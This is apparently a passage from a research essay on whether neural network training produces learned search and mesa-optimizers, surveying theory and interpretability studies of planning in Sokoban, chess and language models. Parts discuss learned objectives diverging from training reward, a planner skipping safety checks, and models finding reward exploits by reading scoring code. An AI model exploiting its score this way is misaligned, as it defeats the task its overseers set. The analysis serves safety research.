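Ivan Vendrov (2022) makes an argument of this kind in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. Kolmogorov complexity, the usual measure of compactness, is the length of the shortest program that performs a given task. It ignores running time, so a fast program scores no better than a slow one of the same length. Vendrov thinks people expect search because human programmers also favour short programs, and the shortest program that solves a problem exactly is usually some kind of search.

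Gradient descent works under different limits. Vendrov imagines a network that has at most 50 serial steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training optimises for the best approximate answer within those limits. The network can do 5 billion operations in total, so if evaluating one plan properly takes a billion, it can evaluate five plans and do nothing else. A better set of heuristics might make better use of those operations.

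Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They expected a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them, and speculated that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. They also thought that highly tuned heuristics would usually work better for models that use far more computation in training than at runtime. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which penalty real training resembles.

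Vendrov allows for exceptions, such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities to exploit. A network loses little by searching there, so a bias toward simplicity could lead training to favour search. Evolution may also have favoured search more than gradient descent does, because a genome has to encode the plan for a brain compactly, while gradient descent sets every weight directly.

Vendrov's conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because he uses "search" for a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. He would not call Gaussian elimination search, since it solves a set of equations directly. By this definition, the factory planner does not search either. It reads the signs of its weights without comparing any plans, yet the result is as extreme as if it had compared them all. Such shortcuts exist only for fairly simple scores, but where they exist, a network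 with limited resources can compute an extreme plan without doing what Vendrov calls search.

### The exchange over volume

In the comments on Vendrov's post, Vladimir Nesov argued that behaviour with a shorter description fills more of weight space, so training from random weights tends to find simple behaviour, even though gradient descent never measures description length. Vendrov replied with the example of a model that is a single matrix. Each simple behaviour such a model can have fills more volume than any one complicated behaviour, but almost every random matrix behaves in a complicated way, so the preference for simple behaviour has practically no effect.

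Deep networks do not seem to share this property of the single matrix, since a tiny fraction of the possible functions had most of the probability in Mingard and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits.

Vendrov partly conceded when Wentworth published his post. He called relaxation and similar methods a strong argument for expecting learned optimizers that look something like A*, even though they require extra computation. He also thought that the recursive structure of search would strengthen this tendency, but only in recurrent networks, which, unlike transformers, apply the same weights repeatedly.

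He still rejected the compression argument, for two reasons. The first was that large models are hard to shrink. If most of GPT-3's 175 billion weights were free to vary, he would expect developers to be able to distill it, meaning train a smaller network to copy it, using 10 to 100 times fewer weights. In practice, he wrote, performance dropped badly after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a basin with half its directions completely flat would already be very large. Bushnaq added that the free directions might not line up with individual weights, in which case developers couldn't shrink the model just by deleting weights.

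Bushnaq's reply seems right, because the volume argument compares policies with each other and does not require most weights to be free. Under the earlier assumption that each used weight has to stay within 1% of its range, a policy that frees an extra 1% of 175 billion weights fills 10^(3.5 billion) times as much space, though a saving that small would be hard to detect through distillation.

Vendrov's other reason concerned weight decay. He thought training generalizes because it finds small weights, measured by the sum of their squares, and not because it finds short programs. Bushnaq suspected that finding small weights was nearly equivalent to finding short programs. His calculations indicated that the Hessian's eigenvalues at a minimum depend on the number and size of the independent features the network computes. Fewer and smaller features mean a broader basin, which sounded to him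 like a measure of complexity, though not necessarily Kolmogorov complexity. Vendrov replied that an equivalence between weight norm and Kolmogorov complexity would be "definitely a crux" for him.

### Weight norm, program length and circuit size

Theorists have since proved results on both sides of this crux. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped networks, which apply the same block of weights again and again, with each weight stored at a fixed precision. For a function f whose shortest program has K bits, the smallest possible weight norm approaches

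K / log₂K

in units set by the smallest nonzero weight, as K grows. The result covers the sum of squares that weight decay penalizes. A program of one million bits corresponds to a norm of about 50,000 and a program of two million bits to about 96,000, so keeping the norm low is almost the same as keeping the program short. Running time does not appear in the formula. In a looped network, a short search that runs for a billion steps has the same minimum norm as an equally short program that stops after ten.

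So Bushnaq's suspicion was close to correct for looped networks, at least at the best possible solution. Musat does not show that training reaches that solution. The theorem also does not extend easily from norm to volume. If we draw each weight of a very wide looped network independently at random, either networks with small norms almost never occur or almost none of the networks ever produce output.

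For networks without loops, the results seem closer to Vendrov's view. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running total, as in a transformer. Jacot defines a measure of the weights that counts connections more heavily the more they affect the output, and shows that keeping it small roughly keeps the equivalent logic circuit small. A circuit needs a separate component for every operation, so its size includes running time.

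Suppose a search takes 1,000 bits to describe and a million operations to run, while a set of heuristics takes 50,000 bits and 100,000 operations. The heuristics make the smaller circuit, even though the search is the shorter program. Jacot notes that choosing the smallest circuit gives worse results than choosing the shortest program roughly when a solution's running time greatly exceeds the length of its description, which is typical of brute-force search. However, the link between weights and circuits is loose, because minimizing Jacot's measure guarantees only that the circuit is no larger than the square of the optimal size. If 1,000 components were enough, the circuit could still have a million. Jacot's measure also differs from the sum of squares that weight decay penalizes.

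### Whether broad basins hold short programs

The claim that flat solutions are simple programs combines two implications, and the much better established one is that large volume implies a short description. Scherlis and Belrose explain why with a coding argument. If a region contains a fraction 2^(−b) of the random starting weights, someone who already knows the architecture and the starting distribution needs about b more bits to identify the region. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves a related result for networks with flat directions, in which the code length depends on how fast the low-loss volume shrinks as the loss threshold falls.

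Wentworth's argument depends on the converse, that a short program fills a large volume. *My impression of singular learning theory*, a LessWrong post, gives the intuition that a sufficiently flexible architecture can implement a simple function with a few of its bits and leave the rest free. According to the post, the theory in this form breaks down if every setting of the weights computes a different function.

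Bushnaq tried to make the converse precise in *From SLT to AIT* (2025). It is easy to prove for ordinary computer programs. If a task needs only 100 bits, at least 2^900 programs of 1,000 bits perform it, because any 900 bits of junk can follow the working part. In a network, the unused weights would have to serve as the junk. We can switch off an unused neuron by giving it a very negative bias, a constant added to its input. Its other weights can then take almost any value too small to overcome the bias, but the bias must stay very negative. Bushnaq could not prove that short programs get their full share of volume even for transformers that write out intermediate steps, and thinks the claim is probably false for arbitrary architectures.

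Even a proof would apply only to networks drawn at random and kept if they fit the data. *deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction* raises the objection that gradient descent, which moves through weight space in small local steps, is typically a completely different way of learning. Pakman and colleagues found that the two methods give more similar results as datasets grow, which weakens this objection somewhat, but only for small image classifiers.

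### A fixed number of layers

The architecture affects how compact a search can be. *Searching for Search*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones during a forward pass. The number of layers therefore limits the number of sequential steps. A layer also can't reuse an earlier layer's weights, so a search that evaluates positions at 50 successive stages needs 50 separately learned evaluators. If each evaluator takes 10,000 weights, the network uses 500,000, whereas a looped network would use 10,000. The search therefore loses much of its advantage in compactness, and much of the advantage in volume that comes from it.

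*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, a partly finished post from 2025, bases a broader argument on this limit. Genes and neurons act repeatedly during a lifetime, so evolution could find a loop through a single mutation. A transformer uses each weight once per forward pass, and the post argues that gradient descent would have to build each round of the loop separately, even though no part is of much use until the others exist. The post also says that a paper often cited for networks' bias toward simplicity measures how simple their outputs are as a function of their inputs, not how simple their internal algorithms are. For example, a chess engine's program can be short even though a list of its moves in every position looks very complicated.

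The critic who wrote the post then found a result that seemed to refute it. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues reported in 2023 that small, simplified transformers could learn to carry out something like gradient descent while they ran. Their task was to look at example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) in the input and predict y for a new x. Suppose we fit a linear rule y = w·x by gradient descent, starting from w = 0 and using half the squared error as the loss. After one step, the prediction is

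η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where η is the step size. This is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by how similar its xᵢ is to the new x. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input, computes weighted sums of this form almost by default. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, the formula predicts 6 for x = 3, which is correct for the rule y = 2x.

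The critic withdrew the argument and published the draft with an admission of error. In a later note, the critic reinstated the argument, saying that a result from an odd variant of gradient descent, in a simplified transformer trained on very particular problems, doesn't show that loops are easy to learn in general.

Both reactions have some basis. The result weakens the claim that the parts of a loop are useless alone. As one commenter pointed out, training will reinforce a layer that performs an optimization step if the step lowers the loss, whether or not other layers do the same. But attention is already close to a gradient step, while most search algorithms have no similarly close match among the network's built-in operations. The learned procedure also minimizes the error of a prediction, which is quite different from maximizing a score over plans.

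### Experiments and proofs on graph search

Graph search is a more direct test. The model is given a list of connections between points, such as stations on a railway map, and must find a path from a start to a target. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that transformers can learn this if the training examples are chosen well. It also finds that the trained model stores, for each point, which other points can be reached from it, and that successive layers merge these records. If A leads to B within four steps and B leads to C within four, one merge shows that A leads to C within eight.

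Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead. Because this distance grows exponentially with the number of layers, a fixed number of layers limits look-ahead less than it seems to.

| Layers | Steps of look-ahead |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 129 |
| 20 | 131,073 |

Having to learn each layer separately also matters less here, because a few copies of the merging step cover a long distance. But the network must be wider when there are more points, and the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist for these deeper models.

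Ma and Sojoudi prove that, with suitable training data, an idealized form of gradient descent teaches a two-layer transformer depth-first search, which follows one path until it hits a dead end, then backs up and tries another. The model writes down each point it visits, which gets round the limit on layers. After training, it can search graphs that it never saw in training.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, transformers had increasing trouble learning to search as the graphs grew. Bigger models did not help, and the difficulty remained when the models could write out intermediate steps. These models learned only from graph problems, so their failure is weak evidence about what current language models can do.

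The trained models fit Wentworth's definition within their narrow domain, because the same weights can search for a route between any two points given in the input. This answers the strongest version of the objection, that gradient descent can't build a retargetable search in a network without loops. It is weaker evidence against Vendrov, who expected search in tasks like randomized mazes, where a network has no shortcuts to learn. The models learned to search only when they had the right training examples, and a preference for large basins neither made up for missing examples nor prevented learning from the right ones.

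These models also do not rank the routes they find, since any path to the target counts as a success. Edge instantiation would require a network to learn a score and a tendency to maximise it, as well as search, and training on graph search teaches neither the score nor the tendency.

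## Planning algorithms found inside trained networks

Researchers have looked inside trained networks to see whether they plan. The most detailed results come from a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle, and others come from a chess network and from language models that write rhyming verse. Nobody built a planning procedure into these networks, so any planning they do came from gradient descent.

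### Probing and activation patching

As a network runs, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some fact from them. For example, to find out whether a game-playing network represents where it will later push a box, researchers record its activations during many games and label each record with what the network went on to do. They train the probe on some of the games and test it on the rest. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

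score_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer. It then picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers keep probes simple so that a probe can't easily work out the answer by itself. They may also train a second probe on the raw input, because if that one does equally well, the first has revealed nothing about the network.

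A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, but producing them requires no planning.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on two slightly different inputs, such as chess positions with one piece in a different place. They copy the activations at one point in the second run into the same point in the first, then let the first run continue. If its output changes substantially, the activations at that point mattered. Two related methods are steering, which adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations, and ablation, which removes part of them, usually by setting it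 to zero.

### A puzzle player with no built-in planner

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Half of the levels used to train the network need about 30 moves or more. With four directions to choose from at each move, there are about 10^18 sequences of 30 moves, far too many for the network to check one by one.

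In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to play Sokoban. The network is recurrent, so it carries activations from one step to the next, and it runs through its three layers three times before each move. It is also convolutional, so it applies the same small sets of weights at every square of the grid. It has no component that simulates the game or builds a tree of moves.

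After a billion steps of training, the recurrent network solved 99% of new levels. An ordinary deep network without recurrence solved 96%, and three networks with planning structures built in solved between 56% and 84%. The recurrent network's performance fell by only 3.5% when it was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven. When Guez and colleagues made it wait up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. They took this as a sign of planning, since a planner should benefit from more time. But they judged planning by behaviour alone, and a network with good rules of thumb might behave the same way.

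In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself in a network of the same design. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe read only the square's 32 activations in one layer, so it needed 160 weights to choose among five answers (the four directions or "never"). The probes did far better than ones that read the board directly. When drawn as arrows on the board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

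The arrows also changed as the network ran. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and some vanished when they turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the decoded plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

They then tested whether the plans guide behaviour. They built levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one, and used the probes' weights to steer the network towards the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials when they steered its own path, and in 56% to 81% when they steered the path of a box. Random steering of similar strength succeeded in about 30% of trials for the agent's path and between 4% and 32% for the box's. The test was fairly easy because the levels were simple and handmade.

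Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. Their probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. By editing the activations the probe read, they changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if any of the other directions worked without trapping the box. Edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end tended to fail.

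### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm from the weights. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations that matches the board. They found that 59 of the 96 channels, which they called path channels, store planned moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square.

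To check these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels carried over from earlier steps but let the network recompute the channels from the board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so their larger number doesn't fully explain the difference.

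A plan starts next to the boxes, the targets and the agent. Weights that respond to these objects put positive values on nearby squares in the path channels. Small grids of weights, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen the path one square at a time. When a square is active, the forward kernel for "right" adds activation to the square on its right. A backward kernel does the reverse, so a path can also grow from a target towards a box. Other kernels handle turns, but their weights are smaller, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it. Together, these kernels contain part of a model of the game, because they encode where a box ends up after each push.

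Walls put negative values into the path channels. These values stop a path from growing through a wall. The extension kernels also spread them back along the path, which erases it. In one 20 × 20 level, a path grew back from the target, passed a junction, turned right and reached a wall. The negative values then spread back and weakened the path at the junction, and another branch grew from there until it connected with the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. Erasing a failed path and trying another is a form of backtracking, as in the depth-first search that transformers learned on graphs.

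If two routes remain, the network has to select one. Each direction's channel strengthens itself and weakens the channels for other directions on the same square. As a simplified example, suppose a box could go down, with an activation of 0.55, or right, with an activation of 0.50. Each round doubles both activations, subtracts the other's previous value from each, and limits the results to between 0 and 1.

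| Round | Down | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If one route is slightly more active than another, the difference grows until only the stronger route stays active. This winner-takes-all step approximates an argmax. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between two directions, both routes stayed active. After a route is chosen, other channels turn it into the agent's next move.

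The pattern of weights behind the winner-takes-all step was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most of them clearly showed the winner-takes-all pattern. Some of the network's behaviour remains unexplained, including what determines when it switches from one box to another.

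### Extra thinking and longer routes

A path grows only a few squares per step, which helps explain why waiting is useful. In the 2024 experiments, six extra steps at the start raised the network's success rate by 4.7%, although the benefit fell slightly beyond 16 steps. Without the extra steps, the network tended to push its first box onto a target about four steps too early in the levels that it needed them to solve.

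The network also learned to give itself more time to plan. At the beginning of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the accuracy of the agent's plans using F1, which counts both missed moves and false predictions. F1 was 51% at the start of these circles and 68% at the same point in other games, so the agent seems to circle when its plan is poor. F1 rose by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at other times. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles.

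Extra time helps only up to a point. The network trained on 10 × 10 boards, and the researchers adapted its output so it could play on larger ones. On simple zig-zag levels, it succeeded on boards up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however much extra time it had. According to the 2025 paper, this is because activation fades as a path grows. On a 40 × 40 board, the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zags of up to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4, a plan on a 40 × 40 board got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack.

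These limits suggest that the network learned a procedure suited to the boards it trained on, rather than a general search algorithm with limited computing power. A textbook search would take more time on a longer corridor but would still reach the end.

### Whether it is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues call their network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, citing its planning process and what they regard as a learned value function. On their account, a path channel's activation at a square measures how good it is to push a box from there in the channel's direction. Targets supply positive values, obstacles supply negative ones, and the winner-takes-all step selects between them.

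This learned objective differs slightly from the training reward. Training favours short routes because each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the path activations do not measure length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route tends to connect with its target first. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two half-built routes in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. It chose the longer one, which would earn roughly 0.6 less reward. When they left three squares to complete on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one.

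Whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on what counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that this type of network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and select the best. They could not find a value for each plan in its activations, and the benefit of extra computation did not track the amount of work a standard search algorithm would need. The later study found competing routes and a step that chooses between them, but the scores belong to individual squares and directions, and the network never seems to add up the value of a finished plan. If competition between partial routes counts as search, "mesa-optimizer" is a reasonable description, but the network is a much weaker optimizer than the argmax in Hubinger and colleagues' formulas.

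It is also unclear whether anyone could give the network a different goal. It can plan for targets in new places, so it is retargetable in the same narrow sense as the graph-search models. But the goal of getting boxes onto targets is built into the weights that respond to targets and start paths there. The interventions in these studies changed the agent's route or next move, but not its goal. A direct test would be to make the network plan towards another kind of square, for example by artificially starting paths there.

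The network is relevant to both sides of the dispute over extreme plans. Like the planners Turner describes, it develops a few promising routes and settles on one without searching for the best possible plan. But it also contains a small stage that maximizes a learned score. In the experiment with the half-built routes, a slight error in that score made the stage select a worse plan, though the only consequence was a longer walk.

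### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess evidence comes from a larger network, built to win games rather than for research. It is part of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines the network with a conventional search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it chooses a move in a single forward pass. It is still rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

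The network treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a word, so researchers can examine its activations square by square. Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version of it could not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network chooses the knight move because it has looked ahead to the checkmate, its activations on h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece is about to move there.

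They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle they made a second position with one small change, which had a large effect on the strong network's choice of move but little on the weak one's. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations for the third move's destination square (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, the largest effect of any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

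One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. A single number, out of about 1.5 million like it in the network, controls how much information passes between these two squares through that head. Setting that number to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In a separate test, a probe identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network had found a single best line.

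Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles likely to reveal look-ahead, keeping only difficult ones that the network had solved. They do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply went to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

Cruz (2025) extended the work to longer lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Counting each player's turn as one move, he found that the fifth move's destination affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle he tested. A probe could also read some information about the seventh move, but its accuracy was low, and he suggests that this is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Different attention heads mattered for different patterns, with one especially important when the line ended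 in checkmate and another when it did not.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Patching the destination of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network compares the two continuations, since damaging one makes the other look better. But he concludes that he can't tell whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. It could have learned that certain arrangements of pieces favour a sacrifice, and the later squares could be part of the pattern.

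These results are relevant to amortized optimization because the networks in engines like Leela learn to predict the moves that the conventional search prefers. Millidge had warned that a network trained on solutions might learn to solve the problem itself, and the chess network seems to have done so to a limited extent. It has no loops, so some look-ahead is possible without a recurrent design. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence.

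### Planned words in language models

Language models produce one word or part of a word at a time, and researchers have studied whether a plan for a later word influences each choice. Some early work used simple block-stacking problems, known as Blocksworld. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2024 study of such problems by Tianyi Men and colleagues among those that found planning representations in particular models. Most recent work uses rhyming couplets, because the first line largely determines how the second must end.

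The best-known example comes from a 2025 Anthropic study, which Maar and colleagues describe in detail. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model wrote a second line comparing the person's hunger to a starving rabbit. Before it began that line, its activations already contained a component for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this component, the model more often ended the line with another rhyme, such as "habit", and changed the earlier words to fit, calling the hunger a powerful habit. They could also make the line end with "green" by inserting a component for that word. The examples are striking but few, and all come from one model that outsiders can't inspect.

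Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", the model has to anticipate "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Removing the components for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold corrected many mistakes, even in middle-sized models that often failed without this change.

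Couplets gave weaker results. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the 14-billion-weight model towards a new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of 60%. The steering also changed earlier words, but those changes did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. Typically, the model began the second line with little planning and retrieved the required sound from earlier text only near the end. In a minority of couplets, it prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

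Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, some also from the Qwen-3 family. Steering the activations of a single word or line break at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme in all the models. To test for backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have made that rhyme more likely. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured theirs.

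The two studies probably disagree partly because they used different tests. Maar and colleagues hid the original rhyme, so even a slight hint in the remaining words could affect the result. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which may have left little for the remaining words to add. The backward test matters more than the forward one because steering the last word of the first line might only change the model's representation of the sound it has to match. The model could then find a rhyme at the end of the second line without planning.

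Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that probing and patching can give different results. They studied models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could read information about the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activations there with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer. The effect was close to zero in every other model, because those models still drew on the rhyming word in the first line. The 63% figure is a rough estimate from five pairs of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%.

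Some language models prepare for words they have not yet written, but in these studies they usually do so over a few words or a single line. A model that selects "rabbit" in advance has a target for its sentence, which is far less than being a planner with a goal. None of the studies identifies a score that a model uses to compare whole plans.

### Reachability and unmeasured flatness

Gradient descent can therefore reach weights that plan, so the reachability argument can't rule out learned search altogether, at least in games that reward looking ahead. The Sokoban results also suggest that such weights aren't rare, though only for one type of network on one game. If fewer than half of training runs produced path channels and extension kernels, the chance of finding them in all five networks would be less than 1 in 32.

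None of the studies cited here measured how flat the loss is around a planning network, whether by the Hessian, basin volume or another measure. The claim that a planner can occupy a broad basin is an inference from two separate findings, that training produces planners and that it tends to end in large basins. The inference is plausible but not certain, because Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent can regularly reach solutions that fill very little of weight space when data are scarce. The Sokoban network kept working when researchers multiplied some of its weights by 1.2, which hints at some tolerance to weight changes. But they tested only one direction in weight space and did not measure how the training loss changed along it.

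Someone could probably measure the basin volume of the Sokoban network, which has about 1.3 million weights, fewer than the image classifier whose volume Scherlis and Belrose estimated. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of correct answers, so they would first have to choose a substitute for the training loss, such as how closely an altered network reproduces the original's moves on a fixed set of boards. They could then compare the planner's basin with that of a network that plays equally well by rules of thumb, if they could find one. This would test Wentworth's argument that search fills more of weight space because it is compact.

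The planners found so far are narrower than the general-purpose search Wentworth has in mind. The Sokoban kernels encode moves on a grid, so they would not work for chess. Maar and colleagues found that, even within one model, rhyming and question answering relied on different components. Hanna and Ameisen describe the abilities they found as piecemeal, and suggest that a model learns to plan for a task when doing so reduces its training loss enough to justify the capacity it uses. This fits Vendrov's emphasis on limited resources better than it fits the idea that training first finds one compact search procedure and applies it everywhere.

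These studies also provide little evidence about how often planners choose extreme plans. The reward in Sokoban and chess covers nearly everything that matters in the game. Neither game has an equivalent of the safety checks that the factory planner learned to skip, so nobody would object to the result even if a planner maximized its score perfectly.

Stronger models may plan more than the language results suggest. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, and their largest model was far less capable than today's leading systems. They also point out that ordinary pre-training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model writes "a" where "an" was needed, training supplies the correct word. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from its own mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan ahead. Such a model can also write out its plan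 as text.

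## Written reasoning and exploits found during a task

A language model that reasons in text can get around the limit on sequential steps in a forward pass. It writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and each token takes one forward pass. The new token then joins the model's input, so a result computed in the last layer can return to the first. A forward pass through 50 layers allows 50 sequential steps, so if the model writes 10,000 tokens before it answers, the longest chain of sequential steps can reach 500,000.

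Each token carries little information, at most 17 bits for a model that chooses from 131,072 possible tokens, although later passes can also look up activations from earlier ones. But text works well as the memory of a search. A model planning a delivery route can write down an order of stops, calculate that the third shop will have closed by then, go back to the second stop and try another order. The small transformer that learned depth-first search similarly wrote down each point it visited.

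The weights stay the same throughout, even if the model's fiftieth plan is far stranger than its first.

Developers train models to reason this way. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and reinforcement learning makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. In Millidge's terms, the step from the text so far to the next thought is amortized, while the whole chain of thoughts can carry out a direct search. A model that can run programs can also try a plan and see its actual score, whereas a planner inside a forward pass has to rely on a learned estimate.

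### Plan length and plan quality

Language models can now write very long plans that work. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Corrêa and colleagues in which GPT-5 did about as well as LAMA, a well-known conventional planning program, on standard problems. Frontier models solved Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, with valid plans of up to 1,194 steps.

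Bohnet and colleagues wanted to know whether such plans are also as short as possible. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since superseded, the rules of Blocksworld, one solved example and a shuffled list of facts about which block was on which. The model had to build a tower out of certain goal blocks, many of them buried under others. It takes two steps to move a covering block to the table and two to move an uncovered goal block onto the new tower, so the shortest plan has length

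C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(m − 1)

where depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and the sum runs over all m goal blocks. In one puzzle, the model had to put a block with seven others on top of it onto a block with three on top. The shortest plan takes 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 steps.

LAMA began to fail or to produce needlessly long plans at about 25 goal blocks, while Gemini 3 Pro still found a shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100. Across this series, Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58% of the problems but found a shortest plan for only 21%. When each tower contained two goal blocks, which made the order of moves matter more, it solved a similar share but found a shortest plan for only 10%. Its valid plans for these problems were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

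The model wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, however large the problem was. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that it runs a search algorithm in its own text. But the steady rate suggests that it compared few alternatives, since exploring many possible plans should have made the reasoning grow faster than the plan. The model seems to have treated each tower as a separate problem and cleared them one by one. When this method no longer gave the shortest plan, the model apparently fell back on a less efficient method. The study is therefore good evidence that a network with fixed weights can work out plans with hundreds of steps, but weaker evidence that it searches for the best one.

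Developers can also train models to look for better plans among many valid ones. In *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026) used tasks such as planning a delivery route, where many routes are valid and a program can score each one with little computation. In one method, they searched for high-scoring solutions and trained the model to imitate them. In another, a conventional solver rated each possible next step. Training on these tasks made models better at optimizing step by step.

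Astorga and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any reasoner. Suppose that the best solution is equally likely to be any of N candidates, and that the reasoner's work so far has revealed I bits of information about which one it is. Then

P(finds the best solution) ≤ (I + 1) / log₂N

With 4 bits of information, the probability is at most 25% for about a million candidates (N = 2²⁰) and at most 12.5% for about a trillion (N = 2⁴⁰).

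The same limit applies if the best-scoring solution is an exploit. A model that knows nothing about a glitch needing 300 precise actions has almost no chance of finding it, as Turner argued about AlphaStar. But if the model can read the program that calculates its score, a few lines of code may give it most of the information it needs to find the exploit. The exploration premise, that a network won't find a long exploit by chance, is therefore much weaker for a model that can read and reason about its task.

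### Whether more search gives worse results

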